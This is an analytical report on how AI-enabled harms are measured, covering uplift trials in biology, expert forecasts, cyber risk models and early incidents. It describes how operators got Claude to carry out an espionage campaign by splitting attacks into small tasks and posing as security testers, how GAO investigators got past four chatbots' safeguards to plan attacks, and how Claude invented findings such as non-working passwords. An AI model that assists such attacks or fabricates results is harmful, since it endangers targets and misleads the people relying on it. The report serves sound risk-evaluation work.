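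Arithmetic can't explain everything, since few people assembled the DNA without AI and even fewer did so with it. A language model can supply the answer to a test question, but in a laboratory someone then has to carry out the answer, and a single mistake can spoil the steps done correctly. Suppose a procedure has ten steps that must all work. If each step works 80% of the time, the whole procedure works 11% of the time. Raising each step to 90% raises the whole procedure to 35%. The chances are better in a real laboratory, where people can repeat failed steps, but the example also shows how a modest improvement in advice could lead to a sudden rise in complete successes.

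Novices also failed to get the best out of the models, even on tasks that involved no lab work. On most benchmarks where Zhang and colleagues could compare them, the best model working alone scored higher than the novices using AI. On a molecular biology test, for instance, the model scored 49% and the novices scored 25%. A benchmark that tests only the model can therefore overstate what a novice would get from it.

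The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) compares the two results and suggests that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more from AI than novices, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. Hong and colleagues found no sign that experience changed the effect of AI, but they could check this only for the task of growing cells, and nearly all of their participants were beginners, so the idea remains plausible but poorly tested.

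### Where trials can mislead

In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had run or were running uplift studies. Biology was the most common subject, and others included cybersecurity, software engineering and medicine. The interviewees agreed that randomised trials are sound in principle, but many of the assumptions behind them fit AI badly.

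The proxy task is the most obvious weakness. The laboratory trial left out buying materials, setting up a laboratory and joining the tasks into one continuous project, so a real attack would be harder. But a real attacker could also take longer than eight weeks, study in the evenings and ask a friend, which the trial's rules prevented. These differences affect both groups' success rates, and it is unclear whether they make U too high or too low. One interviewee also warned that a lack of uplift on one route to a weapon doesn't rule out uplift on others.

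Researchers cannot recruit terrorists for these experiments, so they use paid students or professionals. These participants may be less determined than an attacker and less practised with AI. A second interviewee thought that a complete novice might gain little from AI at first but succeed after six months of learning to use it.

The average effect also matters less here than in most trials. In the internet group, only 14 of the 76 people assembled the DNA, but they included five of the nine who produced the virus. Success was concentrated in a few unusually able people. If AI helps such people a lot and everyone else hardly at all, the average effect will be small, even though the able people are the ones to worry about. Detecting this would take a much larger trial, or one that deliberately recruited able people.

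The internet-only comparison group is also becoming artificial. Search engines now answer questions with AI, so Hong and colleagues had to block those answers, and four of the 76 people in the internet group still admitted occasionally using AI tools. In a few years, hardly any real attacker will be limited to an internet without AI. Researchers could give the comparison group last year's AI instead, but they would then measure the marginal risk added by newer AI and could miss the total increase, a problem one interviewee called the "boiling frog".

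The models can change during a trial. In the laboratory trial, the AI group got access to GPT-5 on day 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35. Everyone in the group got each model at the same time, so the comparison remained fair, but the trial measured the effect of a changing mix of models. Unannounced changes are worse: a researcher running a cybersecurity study told Paskov and colleagues that a model had begun to refuse more requests after an update, and that the team could no longer use the earlier version.

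Finally, a trial takes longer than the time between model releases. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models and employs one of the trial's senior authors, counted four new frontier models released while the trial was running. The results appeared in February 2026, six months after the last session. This delay weakens reassuring results more than alarming ones. If an old model gave novices substantial uplift, a stronger one with the same safeguards probably will too, but an old model's failure to help is weak evidence about its successors.

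METR proposes running a large trial about every six months, relying on benchmarks in between, and tightening a released model's safeguards if the trial finds a problem. This could work for hosted models but can't for open-weight models, because nobody can recall the copies that people have already downloaded. METR accepts that the proposal applies only where a release is meaningfully reversible.

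### Trials of amplified harms

Controlled experiments can study old harms as well as novel ones. Kreps and Kriner studied an old one, faked public opinion, when they sent letters to American state legislators. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, published an experiment on persuasion, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*. They found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations.

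Fraud and influence operations both depend on persuasion, which the researchers could measure directly instead of finding a safe substitute for a dangerous act. Because the donations were real, the result also partly answers the common objection that volunteers in persuasion experiments have nothing to lose. But the experiment compared AI with skilled professionals, so it is most relevant to a gang deciding whether to replace its most persuasive members. It doesn't show how much AI would help a beginner.

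Putting "nearly three times" straight into the formula for the attributable fraction would also be a mistake. People are presumably more willing to give to an honest canvasser than to a stranger with an investment scheme, and AI's advantage may differ between the two. Even if the figure carried over, it would supply only RR, the effect on each attempt. The formula also needs the share of frauds that involve AI, which would still be unknown.

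Trials of common harms can be much smaller. If a human scammer convinces 30% of volunteers and AI doubles this to 60%, about 45 volunteers in each group would be enough for a 90% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a doubling from 6.6% in the laboratory would take about 350 in each group. Volunteers in the scam trial would also be needed for only an afternoon, instead of eight weeks. Researchers could then compare the results with crime records, for example by checking whether the types of scam that AI helps most in experiments are also growing fastest.

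### The government test of public chatbots

A test without a comparison group doesn't measure uplift, though alarming results can make it seem to. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for the US Congress, released *Artificial Intelligence* on 18 November 2026, after covertly testing ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok that spring. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026), investigators randomly assigned two of the chatbots to a scenario involving a bomb and two to an attack on the electrical grid. All four refused some requests but gave usable information within 12 hours of testing.

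GAO called the resulting plans largely viable, but its investigators had combined the chatbots' answers with outside sources and their own experience, so it is unclear how much of the viability came from AI. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports mistakes in the answers, including inaccurate maps, overlooked physical barriers and an attack date when the target event wasn't taking place.

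Anthropic questioned whether GAO's test showed any advantage over an ordinary internet search. GAO replied that a controlled comparison would be useful, but that measuring any gain in speed was outside the scope of its work. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this objection, but it is correct. A second team of investigators, given the same 12 hours and no AI, would have provided the comparison. The 2023 exercise in which students got a chatbot to suggest pandemic pathogens also lacked one.

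The test does show that determined people could get past the safeguards of four popular products. The laboratory trial can't show this, because its participants used models with the safety classifiers switched off. The test's evidence is limited to the products as they were at the time. OpenAI says it repeated the requests that had produced 325 of the responses on its newer GPT-6 Astra, which generally refused more often or gave safer answers, but nobody has independently verified this. Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the investigation, said it made clear that the threat "is no longer theoretical". However, the test contains no evidence that an attacker would have been worse off without the chatbots.

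### Whether cheap benchmarks are good enough

SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* ranks the kinds of evidence about AI and biological weapons from weakest to strongest:

1. theoretical arguments,
2. evaluations of the model on a computer, including benchmarks,
3. uplift studies in a real laboratory,
4. actual incidents and near misses.

SecureBio gives demonstrations, such as single transcripts, no rank of their own because it regards them as a way to present evidence. The government test would presumably fall between a demonstration and an evaluation.

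The ranking works well for its lower three levels. The top level is more doubtful because an incident proves that someone used AI and did harm, but gives little evidence of what they would have done without it. SecureBio concedes that this would be hard to establish, particularly if the first offenders were almost capable already. The fraud records have the same weakness. Evaluators need both trials, which are better evidence of AI's effect, and incidents, which are better evidence that people want to cause the harm and can, so ranking them on a single scale is misleading.

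SecureBio defends benchmarks mainly on cost. It says developing one costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, compared with millions for a trial with enough participants, and rerunning it on a new model costs a fraction of that. The difference looks smaller in METR's figures. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, while METR estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test cost $0.4 million and LAB-Bench, another leading biology benchmark, cost $2.9 million. Still, anyone can rerun a benchmark in time for a release, whereas a trial needs new participants each time.

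The other part of the defence is that benchmarks can rule out a danger. If a model does badly on a test of essential knowledge, even after testers have tried hard to bring out its abilities, it probably can't coach a novice through the work. This is a good argument, but it applies to fewer and fewer models. As METR points out, AI now outperforms experts on most of these benchmarks. A high score can't show that a model is dangerous either, since the models in the laboratory trial had high scores and their users did no better on the main measure. SecureBio can reasonably reply that testers should write harder benchmarks. (It has an interest in the matter, since its own researchers helped to build the Virology Capabilities Test.)

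Benchmarks would be more informative if researchers knew which scores predict success in a laboratory. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest estimating U for a new model from its scores on several benchmarks, using a formula fitted to past trials. Fitting the formula requires many trials, but researchers have run only one large trial in a laboratory. A formula using three benchmarks would need at least four trials before anyone could begin to check its predictions.

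SecureBio suggests a more practical approach, in which researchers would go through the transcripts of a trial, find where bad advice stopped people, and turn those points into test questions for later models. If a new model still recommended the wrong DNA fragments, novices would probably get stuck in the same place, but if it recommended the right ones, one known obstacle would be gone and evaluators would have a specific reason to pay for another trial.

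## Expert estimates of catastrophes that have not happened

A trial can show whether AI helps novices grow cells, but it can't measure how many people would try to start a pandemic or how many would die if one of them succeeded. Nobody has data on these questions, so researchers use expert elicitation, which means asking specialists for probabilities and combining the answers by a set procedure.

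### Delphi rounds and Cooke's weights

The most common procedure is the Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed early in the Cold War. It usually goes like this:

1. The organisers recruit specialists and define the event, the period and the scale.
2. Each expert answers alone and writes down their reasons.
3. The organisers show everyone the spread of answers and the reasons, without names.
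4. The experts revise their answers or keep them, often over two or more rounds.
5. The organisers combine the final answers.

Anonymity makes it harder for a famous professor to sway the group, and the written reasons show when two people have read the question differently. But people also move toward the majority because agreeing is more comfortable, so a narrower spread of answers in the last round doesn't prove that the answers have improved.

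A Delphi study normally counts every expert equally. In 1991, the mathematician Roger Cooke published an alternative that gives more weight to experts who do well on "seed" questions, whose answers the analyst knows but the experts don't. For each seed question, an expert gives a best guess and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. The analyst then calculates two scores, calibration and information. Calibration measures how plausible the expert's record would be if their ranges really did contain the true value 90% of the time. If only four of ten ranges contain it, the expert is almost certainly overconfident, because a well-calibrated person would do that badly about once in 7,000 attempts. Information measures how narrow the ranges are, since an expert could capture nearly every true value by making the ranges very wide. An expert's weight is the product of the two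 scores, and anyone with very poor calibration gets a weight of zero.

Cooke's method needs seed questions that resemble the question being studied. An analyst who wants to know when a volcano will erupt can ask experts about other volcanoes. For an engineered pandemic, the nearest substitutes are questions about laboratory accidents or natural outbreaks, and an expert could answer those well without knowing how a terrorist would use a chatbot.

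### Five experts and three answers

Suppose five experts put the yearly probability of some catastrophe at 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.3%, 2% and 20%. The mean is 4.5% and the median is 0.3%. A third way to combine the estimates is the geometric mean of odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p). Multiplying the five odds together and taking the fifth root gives O = 0.0043, and converting back with p = O/(1 + O) gives 0.43%.

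| Answers | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 4.5% | 0.3% | 0.43% |
| The highest rises from 20% to 40% | 8.5% | 0.3% | 0.53% |
| The lowest falls from 0.01% to 0.0001% | 4.5% | 0.3% | 0.17% |

The mean depends almost entirely on the most worried expert. It is the right choice if one of the five understands the danger correctly and nobody knows which, because each then has a one-in-five chance of being right. The geometric mean makes more sense if all five are working from similar evidence and their estimates are off by some factor, such as three times too high or too low. Very low answers pull it down sharply, and a single zero makes the result zero. The median limits the effect of unfounded extreme answers, whether high or low, but it also limits the effect of a well-founded warning from a minority.

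*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that 1,321 AI researchers who estimated this risk gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, and that the middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%. A journalist could accurately report either the median or the mean, so the choice between them can change a headline.

### The 272 experts

The largest recent Delphi study on AI, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks between September and November 2025. Of these experts, 214 completed all three rounds. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters per risk varied from 34 to 163.

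For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). Harm counted as catastrophic if it involved, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They did this once for a future with no additional measures against AI risks and once for a future with "pragmatic" and cost-effective ones. These are the five risks with the highest average severity:

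| Risk | Average severity, no new measures | Probability of catastrophe, no new measures (95% interval) | Probability with pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

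"Dangerous capabilities" covers harm from abilities such as deception or weapons design, whether through misuse or accident. "Competitive dynamics" means developers or states racing to release unsafe systems. The intervals indicate how much the average might change with another sample of similar experts, not how far the experts as a group might be from the truth.

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe without new measures. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by September 2030 would be at least 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against reading the results this way, because the risks overlap and the experts never estimated the combined probability. But if the experts' averages are right, that probability is more than one in five, because it can't be lower than the highest average for any single risk.

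The scale may partly explain such high numbers. It describes $100 billion in losses as "economic collapse", although that is about a thousandth of the world's yearly output. An expert who pictured the dollar figure would give a much higher probability than one who pictured the collapse. Saeri and colleagues also report the mean, which a worried minority can raise. They concede that people who volunteer for such a survey may be more concerned than their colleagues, and that experts may be especially worried about risks in their own field.

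Nobody has yet seen most of the top-ranked harms on a catastrophic scale, but the ranking mixes observed and unobserved harms. False information, ranked fifth, covers unintentional mistakes by AI systems, which are already common. The category "weapons and cyberattacks" combines intrusions that companies report every month with engineered pathogens that nobody has used. Fraud and scams is not among the five most severe risks or the five that experts most often chose as a top concern. Overreliance on AI, another familiar problem, ranked 20th for severity but eighth for concern.

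The low severity of some familiar harms may depend on whether the experts pictured a single event or added up many small ones. No single fraud costs $100 billion, but Americans reported $20.9 billion of losses to the FBI in 2025, and five such years would pass that threshold. An expert who added up many small frauds, and thought AI caused most of them, would call the total catastrophic.

### The risk of a human-caused epidemic

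A narrower question leaves less room for such misunderstandings. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate record of predicting world events, to estimate the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. Both groups then repeated the estimate for 13 hypothetical advances in AI and for several combinations of safeguards.

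| Situation | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and on DNA orders | 0.4% |

The superforecasters gave similar answers. The safeguards in the last row would remove about nine-tenths of the increase. They include protection against jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions) and a legal duty for companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. The experts also had to assume that the strongest models would stay closed. If open-weight models gained the same ability a few months later, most of the reduction in risk would have to come from DNA screening.

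The two middle rows are hard to reconcile. A model that lets half of all non-experts make influenza virus should be more alarming than one that does well on a written test, yet the median estimate for it was slightly lower (1.25% versus 1.5%). The gap may be noise, or the experts may have taken a high test score as a sign of many other abilities. Either way, the estimates are not precise enough to distinguish between the two.

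A bigger problem is that the test score was no longer hypothetical. Most participants expected AI to match the best virologists on the test after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers now implied a yearly risk of 1.5%. Later that year, the institute surveyed another panel, whose median estimate for a similar event was 0.3%, as Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

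The two panels had different members, and the second could take recent safeguards into account. The first panel may also have imagined that a model with such a score would exist only in a much more advanced world. The conditional estimate was still a poor guide to what specialists would believe once the condition was met. A developer that had adopted the rule "if the model passes this test, treat the yearly risk as 1.5%" would have used a number that the next panel didn't support.

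### Splitting a catastrophe into parts

Someone who answers "0.3%" has combined many guesses in their head, and nobody else can inspect them. A risk model separates the guesses. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine such models in December 2025, each for a different kind of cyberattack. Every model has four factors:

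R = N × f × p × D

R is the expected damage in a year, N is the number of attackers, f is the number of attempts each makes in a year, p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and D is the damage a successful attempt causes. To estimate p, Murray and colleagues divided the attack into steps from the ATT&CK catalogue, such as getting into a network and running malicious code there.

They first set each factor for attackers with little or no AI, using past cases and threat reports. Estimators then judged how the factors would change if the attackers had a model that could solve tasks of a given difficulty in two cybersecurity benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. Anyone who knows a new model's benchmark scores can then use these judgments to estimate the harm.

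Suppose 100 attackers each make ten attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success causes $1 million in damage. The expected damage is $20 million a year. If AI raises each of these four factors by half, a change that would cause little concern in any one of them, the expected damage rises about fivefold, to $101 million, because the increases multiply.

Errors in the factors also multiply. If each of the four factors could be three times too high or too low, and the errors are independent, they partly cancel and the result could be off by a factor of about nine. If one mistaken belief about AI affects all four, the result could be off by a factor of 81. Murray and colleagues handle uncertainty with a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer many times picks a random value for each factor from an expert's range and multiplies the values. They do this for each expert and mix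 the results, which is a form of averaging, so one expert with very high estimates can again have a large effect.

Nine cybersecurity experts supplied estimates for one of the nine risk models, in two rounds with a discussion in between. The companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), recommends giving such experts practice questions and having superforecasters challenge their reasoning. The experts' estimates of AI's effect varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers, than for probabilities. They also varied more as the benchmark tasks got harder, so the panel was least sure about the strongest AI models.

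Because expert panels are slow, Murray and colleagues also used language models to simulate experts, each with its own persona. The simulated experts' probability estimates were close to those of the human experts, but their estimates of quantities were often much lower, which made their estimates of total risk lower too. The gap grew with the difficulty of the tasks. The simulated estimates also expressed more certainty than the human ones, particularly about highly capable AI, where certainty is hardest to justify.

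Agreement among simulated experts is weak evidence. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, the models' answers had a standard deviation of 4.6 percentage points, compared with 23 for the human researchers. Newer models' answers didn't differ noticeably from those of older ones. The language models presumably learned from much the same text, so answers from nine of them may be closer to repeated answers from one model than to independent estimates. This matters for the cyber-risk models because eight of the nine cyber-risk models had no human panel, only one expert who checked the simulated estimates for implausible values.

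In seven of the nine models, the AI of the time already increased the expected damage. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, and say they published them so that specialists can find exactly where they disagree. This is a good reason, because two people who say "0.1%" and "5%" have little to discuss, but if they find that they agree on everything except the number of attackers, they know what to investigate.

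*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, applies a simpler model to epidemics started by a lone terrorist. It assumes that AI raises the share of science and engineering undergraduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza by ten percentage points, and that a study of how an attacker would operate also finds a significant effect. The yearly probability of such an epidemic might then rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. GovAI equates this increase with about 10,000 expected deaths a year, which implies an average of roughly two million deaths per epidemic. If the true average were 200,000, the expected deaths would fall to 1,000, however good the evidence about undergraduates was.

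### Forecasts of known outcomes

The Active Site trial, in which 153 novices attempted laboratory work with or without AI, gave researchers a rare chance to check some of these judgements. Before the results were known, Parry and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists what share of the novices in each group would complete all three core tasks.

| | Internet only | With AI |
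|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. The superforecasters came closest, and the people who knew most about viruses did worst. With so few forecasters, the differences are not statistically significant, but the order stayed the same in more than three-quarters of Parry and colleagues' random resamples.

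The virologists' main mistake was to expect that nearly a third of novices would succeed without AI, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work was when they started. METR says the trial helped settle a major disagreement about novices' ability. The virologists were closer than the superforecasters on AI's relative effect, since their medians imply that AI would multiply the success rate by 1.3, while the superforecasters' imply a doubling. The trial had only nine successes, so it can't rule out a doubling. It shows clearly that most forecasters overestimated how many novices would succeed with AI, but it is weaker evidence that they overestimated how much AI would help.

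Experts have underestimated how quickly AI would improve on benchmarks. The first panel expected models to take until after 2030 to reach a score that one reached within months of the survey. Experts have also overestimated how well novices would do in a laboratory with AI's help. In an estimate of catastrophe, these two errors happen to partly offset each other.

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, this time knowing the trial's results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Their estimates became more similar too, but the forecasters had also seen one another's forecasts, so some of the convergence may have been conformity.

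### From laboratory results to rare catastrophes

Parry and colleagues also checked whether people who forecast the trial well had different views on outbreaks. They picked the 15 most accurate forecasters, ten of them superforecasters and five biosecurity experts. This is a crude version of Cooke's method, with equal weights for 15 people and none for the other 62. The 15 gave a median outbreak risk of 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for the whole panel. That difference is small next to the disagreement within the panel, where a quarter of the forecasters gave 0.005% or less and another quarter gave 1% or more.

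Accurate forecasts of how novices perform in the trial are therefore only weak evidence that the same forecasters can predict epidemics. An epidemic also depends on how many people want to cause one, how the pathogen spreads and how governments respond.

Superforecasters have a better record than most, but they earned it on questions that were resolved fairly soon and on events that aren't extremely rare. Someone who can tell a 10% chance from a 20% chance may not be able to tell 0.1% from 1%. Checking whether events rated at 0.1% happen one time in a thousand would take thousands of resolved forecasts.

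Results from a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity suggest that agreement between forecasters depends more on a historical record than on expertise. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that the experts and superforecasters were closest on the risk of a catastrophe from natural pathogens, which have caused many epidemics, with medians of 0.85% and 1%. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports wider gaps for catastrophes of all kinds by 2100, with medians of 20% for the experts and 9% for the superforecasters, and for human extinction, with medians of 6% and 1%.

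Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that after four months of argument, with rewards for sharing their best points, neither group had materially changed the other's mind. The trial, in which nine students succeeded, moved the median forecaster a little. More experiments on the testable parts of the problem would probably improve the estimates more than larger panels would.

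### Whether to use the numbers at all

Critics object that a figure such as 21.5% looks like a measurement when it is an average of guesses. Rounding it to "about a fifth" would help a little, but the same experts might have said a tenth or a third if the question had used a different threshold. Readers also tend to remember the number without the definition of "catastrophe", and a 20% chance of $100 billion in losses is very different from a 20% chance of human extinction.

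Shared assumptions are a more serious problem, because adding experts doesn't remove them. If any two experts' errors have a correlation of ρ, a panel of n experts is only as informative as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, 46 experts are about as informative as two independent ones, and so are 272. Specialists in AI and biology read much of the same literature, which was thin until recently. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) judged the existing studies to be "nascent, often speculative in nature" or limited in method and transparency. Many of the experts formed their views before better studies appeared.

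Most of these forecasts will also never be meaningfully scored. If no epidemic happens in 2028, estimates of 0.3% and 1.5% will both look right. Experts therefore have little to lose by exaggerating a danger or playing it down, and nobody will learn which experts are unreliable.

The usual reply is that people who refuse to estimate a probability still make decisions that imply one. Suppose a safeguard costs $100 million a year and the catastrophe it guards against would cost $1 trillion. On expected cost alone, the safeguard is worth buying if it lowers the yearly probability of the catastrophe by more than 0.01 percentage points. A developer who declines to buy it is acting as if the reduction were smaller.

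This reply is correct, but it establishes only which side of 0.01 points the developer is on and doesn't make anybody's estimate more accurate. A developer could also reject expected cost as a decision rule and guard against the worst case regardless of its probability, but with a limited budget it would still have to decide which worst cases to take seriously.

The accuracy a developer needs depends on the decision. In the institute's influenza scenario, the median estimates imply that safeguards lower the yearly risk by 0.85 points. If that scenario has a one-in-ten chance of coming true, the expected reduction is 0.085 points. The experts could have overstated the reduction eightfold and the $100 million safeguard would still be worth buying. At a price of $1 billion, the reduction would have to exceed 0.1 points, which is too close to the 0.085-point estimate for any panel to determine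 whether the safeguard is worth buying.

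## First documented incidents

Nobody can score a forecast of a catastrophe that has never happened, so the first real case of a feared harm attracts a lot of attention. Companies announce such firsts fairly often, on very uneven evidence. To be useful for estimating risk, a first has to establish four things:

1. The event happened, outside a laboratory or a test.
2. The person responsible used AI.
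3. AI made a difference, so that without it the harm would have been smaller, later or absent.
4. Somebody suffered harm.

Most announcements contain good evidence that an attacker used AI but little evidence of how much it helped, because a developer's logs don't record what the attacker would have done without it. A "first documented" incident is also only the first that somebody noticed and published. An earlier attacker who ran a model on a private computer may never appear in any record.

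| Case | Did it happen? | Did someone use AI? | Did AI make a difference? | Did harm follow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign run through Claude, 2025 | Yes, according to Anthropic | Yes | It saved labour, but outsiders dispute how much | A handful of break-ins |
| PromptLock ransomware, 2025 | No | Only in a university prototype | There was no attack to affect | No |
| JadePuffer ransomware, 2026 | Yes, according to a security company | Very probably | Mostly speed | A victim lost data for good |
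| Five biology cases, 2026 | Research, but no attack | Yes | Little in one case, unclear in the others | None known |
| Attacks by people who consulted chatbots | Yes | Yes | Usually unknown | Deaths in some cases |

### The espionage campaign run through Claude

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and disclosed in November. Anthropic attributes the operation to a group it calls GTG-1002 and describes as Chinese state-sponsored. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

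An operator entered a target into a framework that the group had built around Claude Code. The framework divided the attack into small technical tasks and gave them to separate instances of Claude, each of which saw only its own part. The operators also claimed to work for security companies that were testing their clients' defences. Claude mapped networks, looked for weaknesses, tried stolen passwords and sorted the data it found. People decided when to move from scanning to attacking, which credentials to use and what to take.

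Anthropic estimates that AI did 80–90% of the tactical work. In its example of finding and exploiting one weakness, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes, or at most about 14% of the total time. But these figures apparently leave out the work of building the framework. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, says in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that people built the framework and that this was the hardest part of the system.

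Claude's requests peaked at several operations per second, which Anthropic treats as proof that nobody was directing each step. The speed does rule out a person typing every command, but ordinary scanning programs have worked that fast for decades, so it doesn't show that the attack needed a language model. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, said in Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* that existing frameworks and scripts could achieve similar efficiencies. In the same article, Mike Wilkes of Columbia University and NYU called the attacks themselves trivial, but thought it was new for AI to coordinate them. These views are compatible, because existing tools could achieve similar results even if having AI run them was new.

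Klein gave the best available estimate of the difference AI made, telling CyberScoop that the work would otherwise have taken about ten people. A state intelligence service can hire ten people, so this was an amplified harm. It is unclear whether ten human hackers would have broken into more or fewer of the 30 targets. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for instance by reporting passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its claims.

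Outsiders could verify little of this. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces defenders use to look for the same attacker. Klein replied that the company had shared them privately. Anthropic did publish indicators with its September 2026 cases. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the campaign but said outsiders could not tell which tasks AI had accelerated and which ones standard tools could have done. This criticism is the most damaging because publishing indicators would not answer it. To tell the difference, defenders would need the prompts, the failed attempts and a record of how often people intervened.

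Others questioned Anthropic's motives. According to The Stack, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a US senator alarmed by the campaign that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture". Anthropic may well benefit from regulation that burdens its competitors, and LeCun worked for one of them, but neither interest helps to establish what happened on the victims' networks.

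Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, wondered why Chinese state hackers would choose an American service that monitors for misuse when they could have used a private model. She suggested that they wanted to be seen. This is speculation, and the hackers may have preferred the better model. But if she is right, the first documented campaign is a poor guide to campaigns by people who want to stay hidden.

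### The claim that the method has spread

In September 2026, Anthropic wrote that this way of operating had "proliferated across every class of actors we investigated". The cyber cases it published involved suspected state spies, criminals after money and politically motivated individuals. One example from each group is enough to make the statement true, so readers can't infer from it how many attackers in any group work this way.

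The criminal cases provide firmer evidence of harm than GTG-1002 did. Anthropic investigated several clusters of suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding payment not to publish it. One affiliate broke into a software provider and extracted data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The affiliate also took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering over 40 companies, in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all of the work. Other affiliates stole over a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and posted it on a public website to pressure the victim to pay.

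ShinyHunters had carried out large thefts before, and Anthropic says criminals were already searching the internet for ways into networks before AI. AI mainly added speed. In one case, an attacker went from a single stolen token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. Anthropic presents this as an increase in both scale and severity, which is plausible, but it gives no comparison with ShinyHunters' earlier thefts.

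"Proliferated" also implies that other attackers copied GTG-1002. They may have, since Anthropic notes that anyone can download attack frameworks that reproduce much of its structure. But researchers at New York University (NYU) had built something similar before Anthropic published its account, so attackers may have had the idea independently once models became good enough. In that case, withholding the account of the 2025 campaign would have done little to slow later ones.

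### Ransomware without a criminal

The NYU project caused the clearest false alarm. On 27 August 2025, the security company ESET (2025) announced that it had discovered PromptLock, which it called the first AI-powered ransomware. Ransomware normally encrypts a victim's files so that the criminal can demand payment for the key. On the infected machine, PromptLock used an open-weight OpenAI model to write new scripts that searched for files, copied them and encrypted them.

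ESET's researchers had found the program on VirusTotal, a Google service that scans files for malware. Its developers told iTnews that they had uploaded it themselves (*Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware*). NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* reports that doctoral candidate Md Raz and his colleagues built it to show that a language model could carry out a complete attack.

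ESET's original announcement called PromptLock a proof of concept and said nobody had seen it in a real attack. After hearing from the researchers, ESET added an update on 3 September but still described the samples as the first known case of AI-powered ransomware. That description is defensible if "ransomware" means a program that can encrypt files, but misleading if readers take "case" to mean a crime. OECD's *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* (2025), an entry in a monitor that separates incidents from hazards, notes that the prototype had caused no actual harm. PromptLock is good evidence that such an attack is plausible, but people briefly mistook it for evidence of an attempted attack.

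On the day ESET announced PromptLock, Anthropic published its report on a low-skilled criminal who sold AI-generated ransomware. SecurityWeek pointed out in *PromptLock Only PoC, but AI-Powered Ransomware Is Real* that although PromptLock was only a proof of concept, hackers were already using AI in encryption and extortion attacks.

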